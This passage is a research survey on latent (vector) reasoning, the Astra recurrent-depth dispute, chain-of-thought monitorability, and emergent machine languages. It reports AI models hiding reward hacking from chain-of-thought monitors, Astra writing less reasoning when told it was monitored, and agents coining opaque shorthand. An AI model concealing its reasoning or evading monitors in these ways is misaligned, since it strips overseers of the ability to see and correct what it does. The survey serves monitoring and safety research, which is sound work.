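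This loss rewards vectors that help predict what comes next. It doesn't require them to preserve the step they replaced, so the model can learn a better representation than the written one. Training is slower because each vector depends on the one before, so with n vectors the model has to run n + 1 times in sequence.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on three tasks. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA ask about chains of made-up categories, and ProsQA, which they designed, has more dead ends. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

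| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Answers only, with blank tokens to compute on | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| iCoT, which removes the written steps token by token | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, but with no vectors | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's stages, with blank tokens as the vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
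| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut scored lower than written reasoning on GSM8k, but it used about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. On ProsQA, it scored almost 20 points higher and used 14 tokens instead of 49. The same training stages without vectors did nearly as well on ProsQA, so most of that gain must have come from the stages. The vectors made a clear difference only on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with blank tokens.

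### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for the ProsQA result. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives an example of a typical question: Every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple? A model that writes its steps has to choose between "wug" and "zug" after "dax". If it chooses "zug", it reaches a dead end and has to go back. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, the written-reasoning model invented a link to get out of a dead end.

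A vector could avoid the choice by including both options, which researchers call superposition. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can search a graph this way. In their construction, the vector after c steps is

t(c) = (sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c steps of the start) / √(number of those nodes)

If each name has its own dimension, the search from Rex goes like this:

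| Steps | Rex | dax | wug | zug | blicket | gorple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first layer labels each link in the question with the names at its two ends. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every link that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the nodes at the other ends. A final operation removes noise and makes the weights equal. To answer, the model compares the entries for "blicket" and "gorple".

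Reasoning in vectors takes at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. With a fixed number of layers, the best method known for written reasoning takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning has to be this slow. Their construction needs vectors with about as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words.

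These vectors express more than a single word, but they have no grammar. The last row shows that Rex is a blicket, but not whether the model inferred this through "wug" or "zug". The model doesn't need to store that step because the question still contains the links. A system that had to store the argument itself would face the binding problem again.

### Whether trained models search this way

Hao and colleagues looked for superposition in a trained model by interrupting Coconut and making it continue in words. One question was about Alex, who belonged to four categories. After one vector, the model gave the first category, "lempus", a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from another of the four. The model had evidently not settled on "lempus". But ordinary language models also spread probability over several words, so this doesn't show that the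 second step built on all four categories.

Zhu and colleagues found stronger evidence in a two-layer model trained from scratch on ProsQA. The model answered almost every question correctly, whereas a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps scored 83%. Its first vector gave far more attention to links that started at reachable nodes than to other links (2.12 against 0.04, on average), as the construction predicts. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically how training produces this behavior in a simplified model. The model's preference for particular links stays bounded, which keeps it from concentrating on one path too early.

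Models pretrained on ordinary language behave differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with Coconut, then removed the vectors, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already dominant in the vectors at the first step, so the models seem to have found it while reading the question. In small models trained from scratch, the vectors did give weight to several possible next nodes, and removing them cut the two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

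Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million weights, a two-layer model with 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with 320 dimensions scored 72.4%. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' construction, which has to store many nodes in one vector.

Pretraining may discourage superposition because it rewards a model for predicting one particular next token. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several word embeddings, its last layers settled on a narrow set of tokens, and this tendency grew steadily during pretraining. They also tested Soft Thinking, which feeds a model a mixture of candidate words weighted by probability. In QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, the mixture produced nearly the same activations as the most probable word alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Many of the mixtures combined tokens such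 as two kinds of bracket rather than alternative lines of reasoning.

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports the opposite for a different training method, which compresses stretches of written reasoning into vectors and keeps the vectors close to the model's vocabulary. Models trained this way scored higher on six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on written steps, and their vectors appeared to combine several chains of reasoning. So the negative results may apply to Coconut's training rather than to pretrained models in general.

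### Reading the intermediate vectors

The usual way to read a latent step is to apply the model's output layer to it and list the words that score highest. Hao and colleagues did this for a few arithmetic problems and found intermediate results of the calculation. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested this technique systematically on Coconut and on CODI, a method that trains latent and written reasoning side by side and aligns their activations at a key token. The tests used GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion.

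Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the latent models needed their vectors. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, these models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors, while models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps. Reading the vectors would therefore reveal little about how the latent models solved these tasks, so they confined the rest of the study to arithmetic.

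Carmen's problem is one of theirs. In Coconut's first vector, the ten highest-scoring words included 3 and 10, and the top word in the next vector was 30. A later vector had 5 and 8 near the top, the next had 40, and the last had 70. A program searched for such sequences across the whole test set and compared them with known correct solutions.

| Where the program looked for a complete solution | How often it found one |
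|---|---|
| Correct answers, Coconut on GPT-2 | 93% |
| Correct answers, the other three models | 65–71% |
| Wrong answers, all four models | 24–36% |
| Solutions to other problems, best of five | 2–8% |

The low rate for other problems' solutions shows that the lists of words weren't so long that they would match any solution. But the program could also take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for a problem's own solution fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and to between 8% and 17% for the other three models, whose vectors usually held only the results of steps. The vectors rarely showed whether the model was adding or multiplying, so a reader has to infer the operation from the numbers, much as they would infer how words relate in a list without syntax.

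Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to read solutions without knowing them in advance. If a vector showed 30, their program might propose 10 × 3 as its source. It then changed the 3 in the question, say to 4, and checked whether the vector changed to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, this produced a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama.

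These checks changed the question, not the vectors, so they show what the vectors track but not whether the model computed its answer from them. The number of reasoning steps may be another limit. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which applied the same kind of decoding to CODI, found the intermediate values in problems with fewer than three steps.

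These models' vectors may resemble written steps because the models all learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the method may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

### The dispute over Astra

Latent reasoning became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, when *The Information*, a technology publication, reported on the design of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. An anonymous source said Astra used "recurrent depth", meaning it ran some layers more than once before producing each token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer model runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which gives it the depth of an eight-layer model.

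Unlike Coconut, such a model still outputs a token after each run and doesn't pass its final vector on to the next position. But it can do more computation between written tokens. Safety researchers call reasoning in vectors "neuralese", and feared that Astra was a step toward it.

Most of the fear was about what might follow. In Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organization Redwood Research, was unsure whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence massively and make monitoring impossible. In Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), others said that rival companies would probably copy the technique and extend it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct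 how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". His position was awkward because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning.

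The reply makes sense if depth is what matters. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice has the same depth as a 64-layer model, and nobody had objected to companies adding layers. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, likewise argues that reusing layers doesn't hide a chain of thought, and that a larger model would also need fewer written steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this depth, called opaque serial depth, as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret.

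Even doubling a model's depth may matter a lot. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without written steps. By that estimate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, though the figure is uncertain and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The same article quotes Geoffrey Irving, who consulted experts on the mathematics of circuits and concluded that a limit on depth gives real assurance only if it is very low.

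Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. Published research gives mixed evidence on how high such a dial could be set. An AI-written survey in the same article describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. More recent looped models used fewer loops. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far with 20 billion weights, used two.

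OpenAI made the claim about depth on the record, but outsiders couldn't check it because the company had not published GPT-4's number of layers. An anonymous source first reported the use of recurrent depth. Pachocki didn't deny it, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that there was some. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treated it as established that a change of architecture let models compute for longer before each token. The number of loops, and whether OpenAI could easily raise it, remained speculation.

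OpenAI confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the company's safety report found that Astra sometimes wrote less of its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. This doesn't show that recurrence was the cause.

### What favors readable steps

Readable reasoning is partly a by-product of how companies train language models. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to use words roughly as people do, and Redwood Research considers this the main reason chains of thought are interpretable. Because a model has a limited number of layers, it has to work through long calculations in those words. Human text also contains many worked solutions for a model to learn from, but no latent vectors. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without written steps to start from, it did no better than a model trained only on answers.

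Reasoning in vectors instead of words can save computation. A model has to run once for every token it writes, and many of those tokens serve only to make a fluent sentence. The Russian business publication Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

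Reasoning can also become less informative while remaining in plain English. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. When they penalized the second model for thoughts about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, as The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* recounts.

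Researchers have also measured how well models can control their written reasoning on request, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". A model that can do this easily might also be able to leave out something a monitor needs to see. The results were reassuring in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made them much worse. By September, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking.

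OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase this control. Models that predicted text better could solve more problems without writing any steps, and some architecture changes had the same effect. OpenAI cautions that both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but it expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Keeping the reasoning in words would therefore not be enough to keep it readable.

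## Symbol systems that networks invent in training

A language model's written reasoning starts out readable because the model learned its words from people. Networks can also learn to use symbols that mean nothing when training begins. In emergent language research, two networks with no earlier training exchange symbols to complete a task that neither can do alone, and researchers then work out what the symbols have come to mean. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews this field. Because people supply neither the words nor the grammar, these experiments can show whether training alone produces a compositional code.

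### The referential game

Most of the experiments use a version of the referential game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo et al., 2020), a speaker network receives an object, such as a blue box, and sends a short string of symbols. A listener network receives the string and several objects, and has to pick the one the speaker saw. Both networks get a reward if the choice is right.

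Choosing a discrete symbol blocks the gradient, and a common way around this is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The speaker draws its symbols at random according to their probabilities, and training then makes the drawn symbols more or less probable depending on the reward:

change in score = step size × reward × slope of log p(symbol sent)

Suppose a speaker that sees a blue box sends "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. It sends "a", the listener picks the box, and the reward is 1. The slope of log p(a) is 0.4 with respect to the score of "a" and −0.4 with respect to the score of "b". With a step size of 0.1, the first score rises by 0.04 and the second falls by 0.04, which raises the probability of "a" to about 0.62. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.58.

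Learning this way is noisy because a lucky guess by the listener reinforces whatever the speaker sent. Researchers usually subtract the average reward to reduce the noise, and add a small bonus for unpredictable choices so that the speaker keeps trying alternatives. If the listener outputs probabilities, it can learn by ordinary gradient descent.

The reward depends only on whether the listener succeeds, so a code that gives every object an arbitrary name gets the same reward as a system of adjectives and nouns. Arbitrary codes are also far more numerous. For 64 objects in eight colors and eight shapes, and two-symbol messages from an alphabet of eight, Ren and colleagues' formulas give roughly 10⁸⁹ codes in which every object has a different message. Only about 3.3 billion of these are fully compositional, so a code picked at random would almost never be.

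### Restricting the channel

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what it takes for networks to invent a language-like symbol system. They used 64 objects, each with one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four styles. An answering network saw one object. A questioning network did not see it, but was told which two attributes to find out and could ask two one-symbol questions. The reward was 1 for getting both attributes right and −10 otherwise.

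The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. In all three settings below, the networks were always right about the training objects. Guessing would get both attributes right about 6% of the time.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
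| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and named the whole object with a pair of symbols. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a red filled triangle. Because these pairs stood for whole objects, the code had none for new objects.

The second setting has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it wanted, rather than a single attribute. The answerer used its two symbols together to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations, so the second symbol meant nothing without the first.

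A compositional code appeared only when the answerer had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. It could no longer spread one answer over two symbols, so each symbol had to answer the current question. For a red square, it sent 2 when asked about the shape and 4 when asked about the color. In reply to a question about color, 2 would have meant purple.

The experiment by Kottur and colleagues is weaker evidence for spontaneous grammar than it may seem. They chose three question symbols and four answer symbols because they knew that the world had three attributes with four values each. Nobody could choose the number of symbols so exactly for pharmacology. They also changed the vocabulary and the memory at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The test set was small, with only about 13 of the 64 objects.

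### Codes that work without being compositional

Small worlds may also make networks look less able than they are. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) varied the number of attributes from two to four and the number of values each could take from four to 100. The listener had to reconstruct the object instead of picking it out. They withheld 10% of the combinations from training, so a pair of networks might train on blue triangles and red circles and then be tested on blue circles.

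In large worlds, the networks handled the withheld combinations almost perfectly, without any special restrictions. But this success had little to do with how compositional the codes were. Accuracy correlated significantly with any of three measures of compositionality in only four of 141 settings. In one setting with 10,000 possible objects, codes with more than 98% accuracy had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

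One of the other two measures, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in a message is about a single attribute:

score = average over positions of [I(best attribute) − I(second-best attribute)] / H

Here I is the number of bits that the symbol in that position reveals about an attribute, and H is the number of bits the symbol carries in total. The orderly toy code for colored circles and squares, from the discussion of topographic similarity, scores 1 because each letter fully reveals one attribute and nothing about the other. The shuffled code scores 0.5 because its first letter reveals the shape, but its second reveals nothing by itself.

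Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one code that scored 0.70 and had over 99% accuracy on new combinations. It described objects with two attributes, each with 100 possible values. Two symbols per message would have been enough, but the networks had three and used them all. They kept some symbols in place, shuffled the others among the messages, and recorded how often the listener still got each attribute right.

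| Symbols left in place | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% |

The third symbol usually gives the first attribute, and the second symbol usually gives the second attribute. Both symbols are sometimes ambiguous, and then the first symbol, which means almost nothing on its own, resolves the ambiguity. When the first symbol was shuffled, the listener got both attributes right only 61% of the time. A person with a dictionary for the second and third positions would understand most of this code, but would also need a list of exceptions to read it reliably.

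Human languages have ambiguous words too, and people resolve them from context. Conklin argues in his 2025 thesis that codes of this kind are compositional but contain variation, including homonyms, and that neural networks reliably develop compositionality with variation. On this view, measures based on one symbol per meaning wrongly score irregular codes as lacking structure. The criticism is fair, although irregularity still makes a code harder for people to learn.

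Positional disentanglement does have advantages. Among codes that scored above 0.5 on this measure, 90% gave more than 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 11% of codes with a topographic similarity above 0.5. Chaabouni and colleagues also froze some successful speakers and trained new listeners to understand them. The more compositional a code was, the faster new listeners tended to learn it, with a correlation of 0.87 for listeners of the original design but only 0.35 for listeners of a different design. Ease of learning could matter more than generalization in a shared knowledge store, where later networks have to read what earlier ones wrote.

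Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, dispute even this advantage. They designed non-compositional codes by hand and found that networks could learn them as fast as compositional ones, or faster, depending on the task. One such code rotates a pair of coordinates by 45 degrees, so that each number in the message mixes both coordinates. They suggest that researchers stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for properties such as fast learning. That seems right for codes that only machines use, but if people have to read the code, parts with separate meanings are worth having even if they don't help networks learn.

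### Relearning by newcomers

Linguists have long suspected that human languages are regular partly because every generation has to learn them from a limited number of examples. Ren and colleagues turned this idea, called iterated learning, into a training method. Each generation begins with a new speaker and a new listener and goes through three phases:

1. The new speaker trains briefly on objects paired with the previous speaker's messages, and the new listener then trains with the new speaker.
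2. The two play the referential game, and both learn from the reward. This weeds out messages that fit more than one object.
3. The speaker names the objects, and its messages become the next speaker's lessons.

The method works because networks learn regular patterns sooner than exceptions. When a new speaker studied an irregular code, its messages at first became more regular than the code, then less regular as it memorized the exceptions. Stopping its training early keeps the patterns and loses some of the exceptions. After 80 generations, topographic similarity averaged about 0.94 when each speaker had studied for 1,500 rounds. It was 0.20 with 100 rounds, which was too few to pass anything on, and 0.84 with 8,000.

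Ren and colleagues then withheld some of their 64 objects during training. The table shows how often the listener picked correctly when the speaker described a withheld object.

| Networks replaced in each generation | 8 withheld | 16 withheld | 32 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Listener | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Speaker | 59.8% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 75.5% | 55.8% |

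Replacing both made a very large difference, even though every version was at least 94% accurate on the training objects. Topographic similarity and accuracy on withheld objects had a correlation of 0.93, which seems to contradict Chaabouni and colleagues' finding. The size of the world may explain why the results differ. With 64 objects, a network can memorize an irregular code, but only a regular code extends to new objects. With 10,000, even a fairly irregular code must have some general rules. The correlations also measure different things, because Ren and colleagues pooled runs with different amounts of study, while Chaabouni and colleagues compared runs within one setting at a time.

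In all these games, the input listed each object's attributes separately, so the networks did not have to discover that an object has a color and a shape. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) shows how much this can matter. The networks had to communicate how many there were of two kinds of object. Relearning produced a compositional code when the input listed the two counts separately, and a fairly regular one when the input was an image, but not when it was a "bag" of items without separate counts.

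Recent experiments use less artificial tasks. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), networks look for food together and learn how to act and what to send at the same time. Their codes showed compositionality and displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not present. Group size and the timing of the task influenced which properties developed. These results suggest that cooperation can encourage structure without a hand-picked vocabulary, but foraging is a very different task from recording facts about enzymes.

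### Translating an invented message

People need a way to interpret messages in an invented code without a bilingual speaker. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs. Its networks exchanged vectors instead of discrete symbols. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding.

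The method first computes what a listener should believe about the speaker's situation x after receiving the message z:

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′)

The sum covers every situation the speaker might be in. The method computes the same beliefs for each phrase that people used in the game, and picks the phrase whose beliefs are closest. It measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

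D = Σ p(x | z) log [p(x | z) / p(x | phrase)]

This is averaged over the contexts in which the message occurs.

Suppose a game has three shapes: a hexagon, another shape with many sides, and one with few. A network's message means "hexagon", but the other language has only the words "few" and "many". After "many", the listener gives the hexagon a probability of 0.5, so the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. After "few", that probability is zero and the divergence is infinite. The best translation is therefore "many".

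The translation that best preserves the listener's beliefs can differ from the one that leads to the best action. Suppose the listener has to pull a lever for "large" or "small", and both the hexagon and the shape with few sides are large, while the other shape with many sides is small. Translating the hexagon's message as "few" would get the right lever pulled every time, but would give the listener a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them. They also proved that in simple games this choice reduces the listener's reward by a limited amount. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the divergence, in natural logarithms, is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly loses no more than √(2D) on average. For D = 0.02 that is 0.2, but from D = 0.5 upward the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees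 nothing.

The researchers tested the translations with a program that imitated human listeners. The program decided which of two situations a message described, and it agreed with real people's judgments 77% to 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. *Translating Neuralese* compares the method with a more conventional one, which picks the phrase that people would most probably use in the same situations.

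| Game | Network to network | Translated by beliefs | Translated conventionally | Person to imitation listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 100% | 86% | 72% | 83% |
| Birds | 95% | 75% | 57% | 77% |
| Driving | 85% | 57% | 45% | 77% |

Matching beliefs clearly works better, but the driving messages remained nearly unreadable. The gap between the networks' own accuracy and the accuracy after translation is an upper estimate of what was lost in translation, since some of the gap comes from the imitation listener's mistakes. The vocabulary was also very limited, with only 50 common two-word phrases to choose from for birds. The method treated each message as a whole, so it produced a dictionary with no grammar.

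### An operation that means "not"

In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for grammar in the messages one neural network sent to another. The speaker network saw a collection of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and sent a vector of 64 numbers. The listener network used the vector to decide whether each object was a target. People had played the same game in English, and the data included a logical formula for each of their descriptions.

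A vector that picks out the right objects in one collection could mean "the red ones", "the triangles" or something else that fits. To tell these meanings apart, the researchers kept the vector and changed the collection. They recorded the listener's decisions across many collections in a table of what the vector was true of, and compared it with the same kind of table for the human descriptions. The human description of a scene correctly predicted 92% of the listener's decisions about single objects, and 35% of the complete tables matched exactly. The assumption that the vector only listed the original targets correctly predicted 74% of the decisions and 5% of the tables.

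The researchers then collected pairs of vectors f and f′ whose tables matched a description and its opposite, such as "red" and "not red". They looked for one matrix N that turned the first member of every pair into the second, by minimizing

Σ ‖N f − f′‖²

When the vectors for new messages were multiplied by N, the listener's decisions agreed with the negated description for 97% of objects, and 45% of the tables matched completely. No such matrix would work on new messages if the network had an unrelated vector for each meaning. Geometrically, negation roughly reflects a vector through a central point.

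"Or" and "and" take two inputs, so for each word the researchers looked for a matrix M such that M f + M f′ equals the vector for the combination. The results were weaker. For "or", 92% of objects and 19% of tables agreed. For "and", 90% of objects and 37% of tables agreed, but the theory that the vector lists its targets already predicted 81% of the objects.

These edits have a stated effect, so a person can apply N to a message and predict what the listener will do, even though no single number in the vector has a readable meaning. This also suggests how a QNR could acquire a rule for "not", which its formal definition does not supply. But a language must allow operations to apply to one another's results, as in "not red or not square", and Andreas and Klein left open what happens in such cases. Negation was also useful in this game because many of the target sets were easiest to describe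 by what they excluded.

### Learning a vocabulary from images

A network can also develop discrete codes without a partner, by compressing its input. *Neural Language of Thought Models* (Wu, Lee and Ahn, 2024) presents one such system, NLoTM, named after Fodor's language of thought hypothesis. It learns to describe images of simple scenes with one code for each property of each object. The researchers compare the properties to words, the objects to sentences and the scene to a paragraph.

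The codes come from vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. Suppose an encoder network turns part of an image into z = (0.9, 0.2), and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The squared distances from z are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the first entry replaces z. A decoder network receives (1, 0) instead of z when it rebuilds the image, and "entry 1" now works as a symbol.

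Rounding to the nearest entry has no useful slope, so training simply ignores it. It works out how the loss would change if (1, 0) moved slightly, and applies the same slopes to z. This is only an approximation, and it works best if z stays close to its entry. The standard loss encourages that with two extra terms:

loss = ‖image − rebuilt image‖² + ‖z − e‖² + β ‖z − e‖²

The first extra term moves only the entry e, and the second, weighted by β, moves only the encoder's output z. Wu and colleagues replace the first term by moving each entry toward a running average of the vectors that select it. If the average keeps nine tenths of the old entry, an entry at (1, 0) selected by the vector (0.9, 0.2) moves to (0.99, 0.02). They also reset rarely used entries, since the network might otherwise end up using only a few symbols.

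Earlier systems gave a code to each small patch of the image, and a patch may contain half a sphere and some background. NLoTM first divides the image among several "slots" that compete for each part of it, so each slot tends to end up with one object. It then cuts each slot's vector into equal blocks and gives each block its own codebook, which all the slots share. Because each codebook has to serve every object, each block tends to specialize in one property, such as color. Separate codebooks also need far fewer entries than a single codebook for whole objects would.

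Wu and colleagues tested the codes on images of four objects, one of which had a property the others lacked. A second network had to identify that object from the codes. It was trained on nine shapes and four colors, then tested on three other shapes and three other colors. NLoTM itself had been trained on all of these shapes and colors. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| What the second network received | Accuracy |
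|---|---|
| Patch codes, as entry numbers | 24.0% |
| Patch codes, as vectors | 55.6% |
| Property vectors without a codebook (SysBinder) | 67.6% |
| NLoTM codes, as entry numbers | 46.8% |
| NLoTM codes, as vectors | 99.1% |

The last two rows differ only in whether each symbol comes with its vector. Two entries can both stand for blue, which can be seen from their similar vectors but not from their entry numbers. SysBinder's vectors have the opposite weakness because they vary between blue objects. So the best representation for this task combined discrete parts with learned vectors, as a QNR with a fixed vocabulary would.

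NLoTM's advantage was smaller on a harder task with 137 colors. On familiar objects, SysBinder was right 79.6% of the time and NLoTM 75.9%. On new combinations, SysBinder scored 70.1% and NLoTM 71.2%. Rounding probably loses some fine distinctions when there are so many colors.

NLoTM can also generate new scenes, because a transformer learns to predict the codes one after another, as a language model predicts words. When the training images showed four objects on a textured background and followed the odd-one-out rule, 42% of the images NLoTM generated followed the rule too, compared with 30% for the better of two patch-based systems.

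Training doesn't specify which block stands for color or which entry means blue. A person has to work that out by looking at many images, but only once per entry. The grammar is very limited because a scene is just a collection of objects with properties, and no code links one object to another. The system could represent a large blue cube and a small red one, but not a relation such as "more strongly than".

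### Shorthand among language-model agents

Language-model agents start with a full human language but can make it harder to read. On September 15, 2026, the Guardian reported on an experiment by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York. The Insider, a Russian news outlet that examined the laboratory's full report, describes eight virtual worlds, each starting with ten agents. Seven worlds used models from a single developer, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents managed resources, built tools and voted on decisions, in most cases for 16 days. They had lasting memories and more than 120 tools, according to Mediafax's *Chatboții IA au dezvoltat un limbaj secret, imposibil de înțeles de oameni*.

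Agents coined expressions that other agents adopted, though nobody had asked them to invent a language. In the world of Mistral's models, the phrase "ledger remembers who" appeared about 5,000 times, as a reminder that the record of past actions would affect an agent's reputation. Some phrases were harder to interpret. One of Anthropic's agents wrote of a paper that "ate three cold hands" and became more honest each time. "Cold hands" was the agents' term for independent reviewers, so this probably meant that three reviews had made the paper more accurate.

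Antena 3's *Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil* also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" for an agent that makes tools for others. Another DeepSeek phrase, which equated demurrage (a charge for leaving shipping containers too long) plus oral memory with a valve, remained obscure even after someone had looked up the words.

The agents in these examples still use English syntax, but their vocabulary has changed. The phrases work like idioms, and interpreting them took the surrounding conversation, knowledge of what the agents were working on, and some guesswork. A stricter test of an interpretation would be to replace "cold hands" with "independent reviewers" in the messages and see whether the other agents still acted the same way.

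The Insider reports that, by the laboratory's measure, 40% of messages were unintelligible in the world of Google's Gemini models, 35% in the world of OpenAI's models and 30% in the world of Anthropic's Claude. Other language models made these judgments. They were told to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning, so the figures do not measure how many messages human readers actually failed to understand. Mediafax gives higher figures for the first days, about 55% for Gemini, 50% for OpenAI and over 40% for Claude. It also gives about 20% for DeepSeek. If The Insider's figures are averages over the whole experiment, the language may have become somewhat clearer after an early peak in unintelligibility, which would not fit press accounts that it grew steadily more opaque.

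The laboratory's report notes that shared jargon is not in itself a sign that agents are hiding something. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that Tony Thorne, a linguist at King's College London, compared the messages to *Finnegans Wake* and to professional jargon, which insiders understand and outsiders don't. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, concluded that being able to observe agents doesn't mean being able to understand them.

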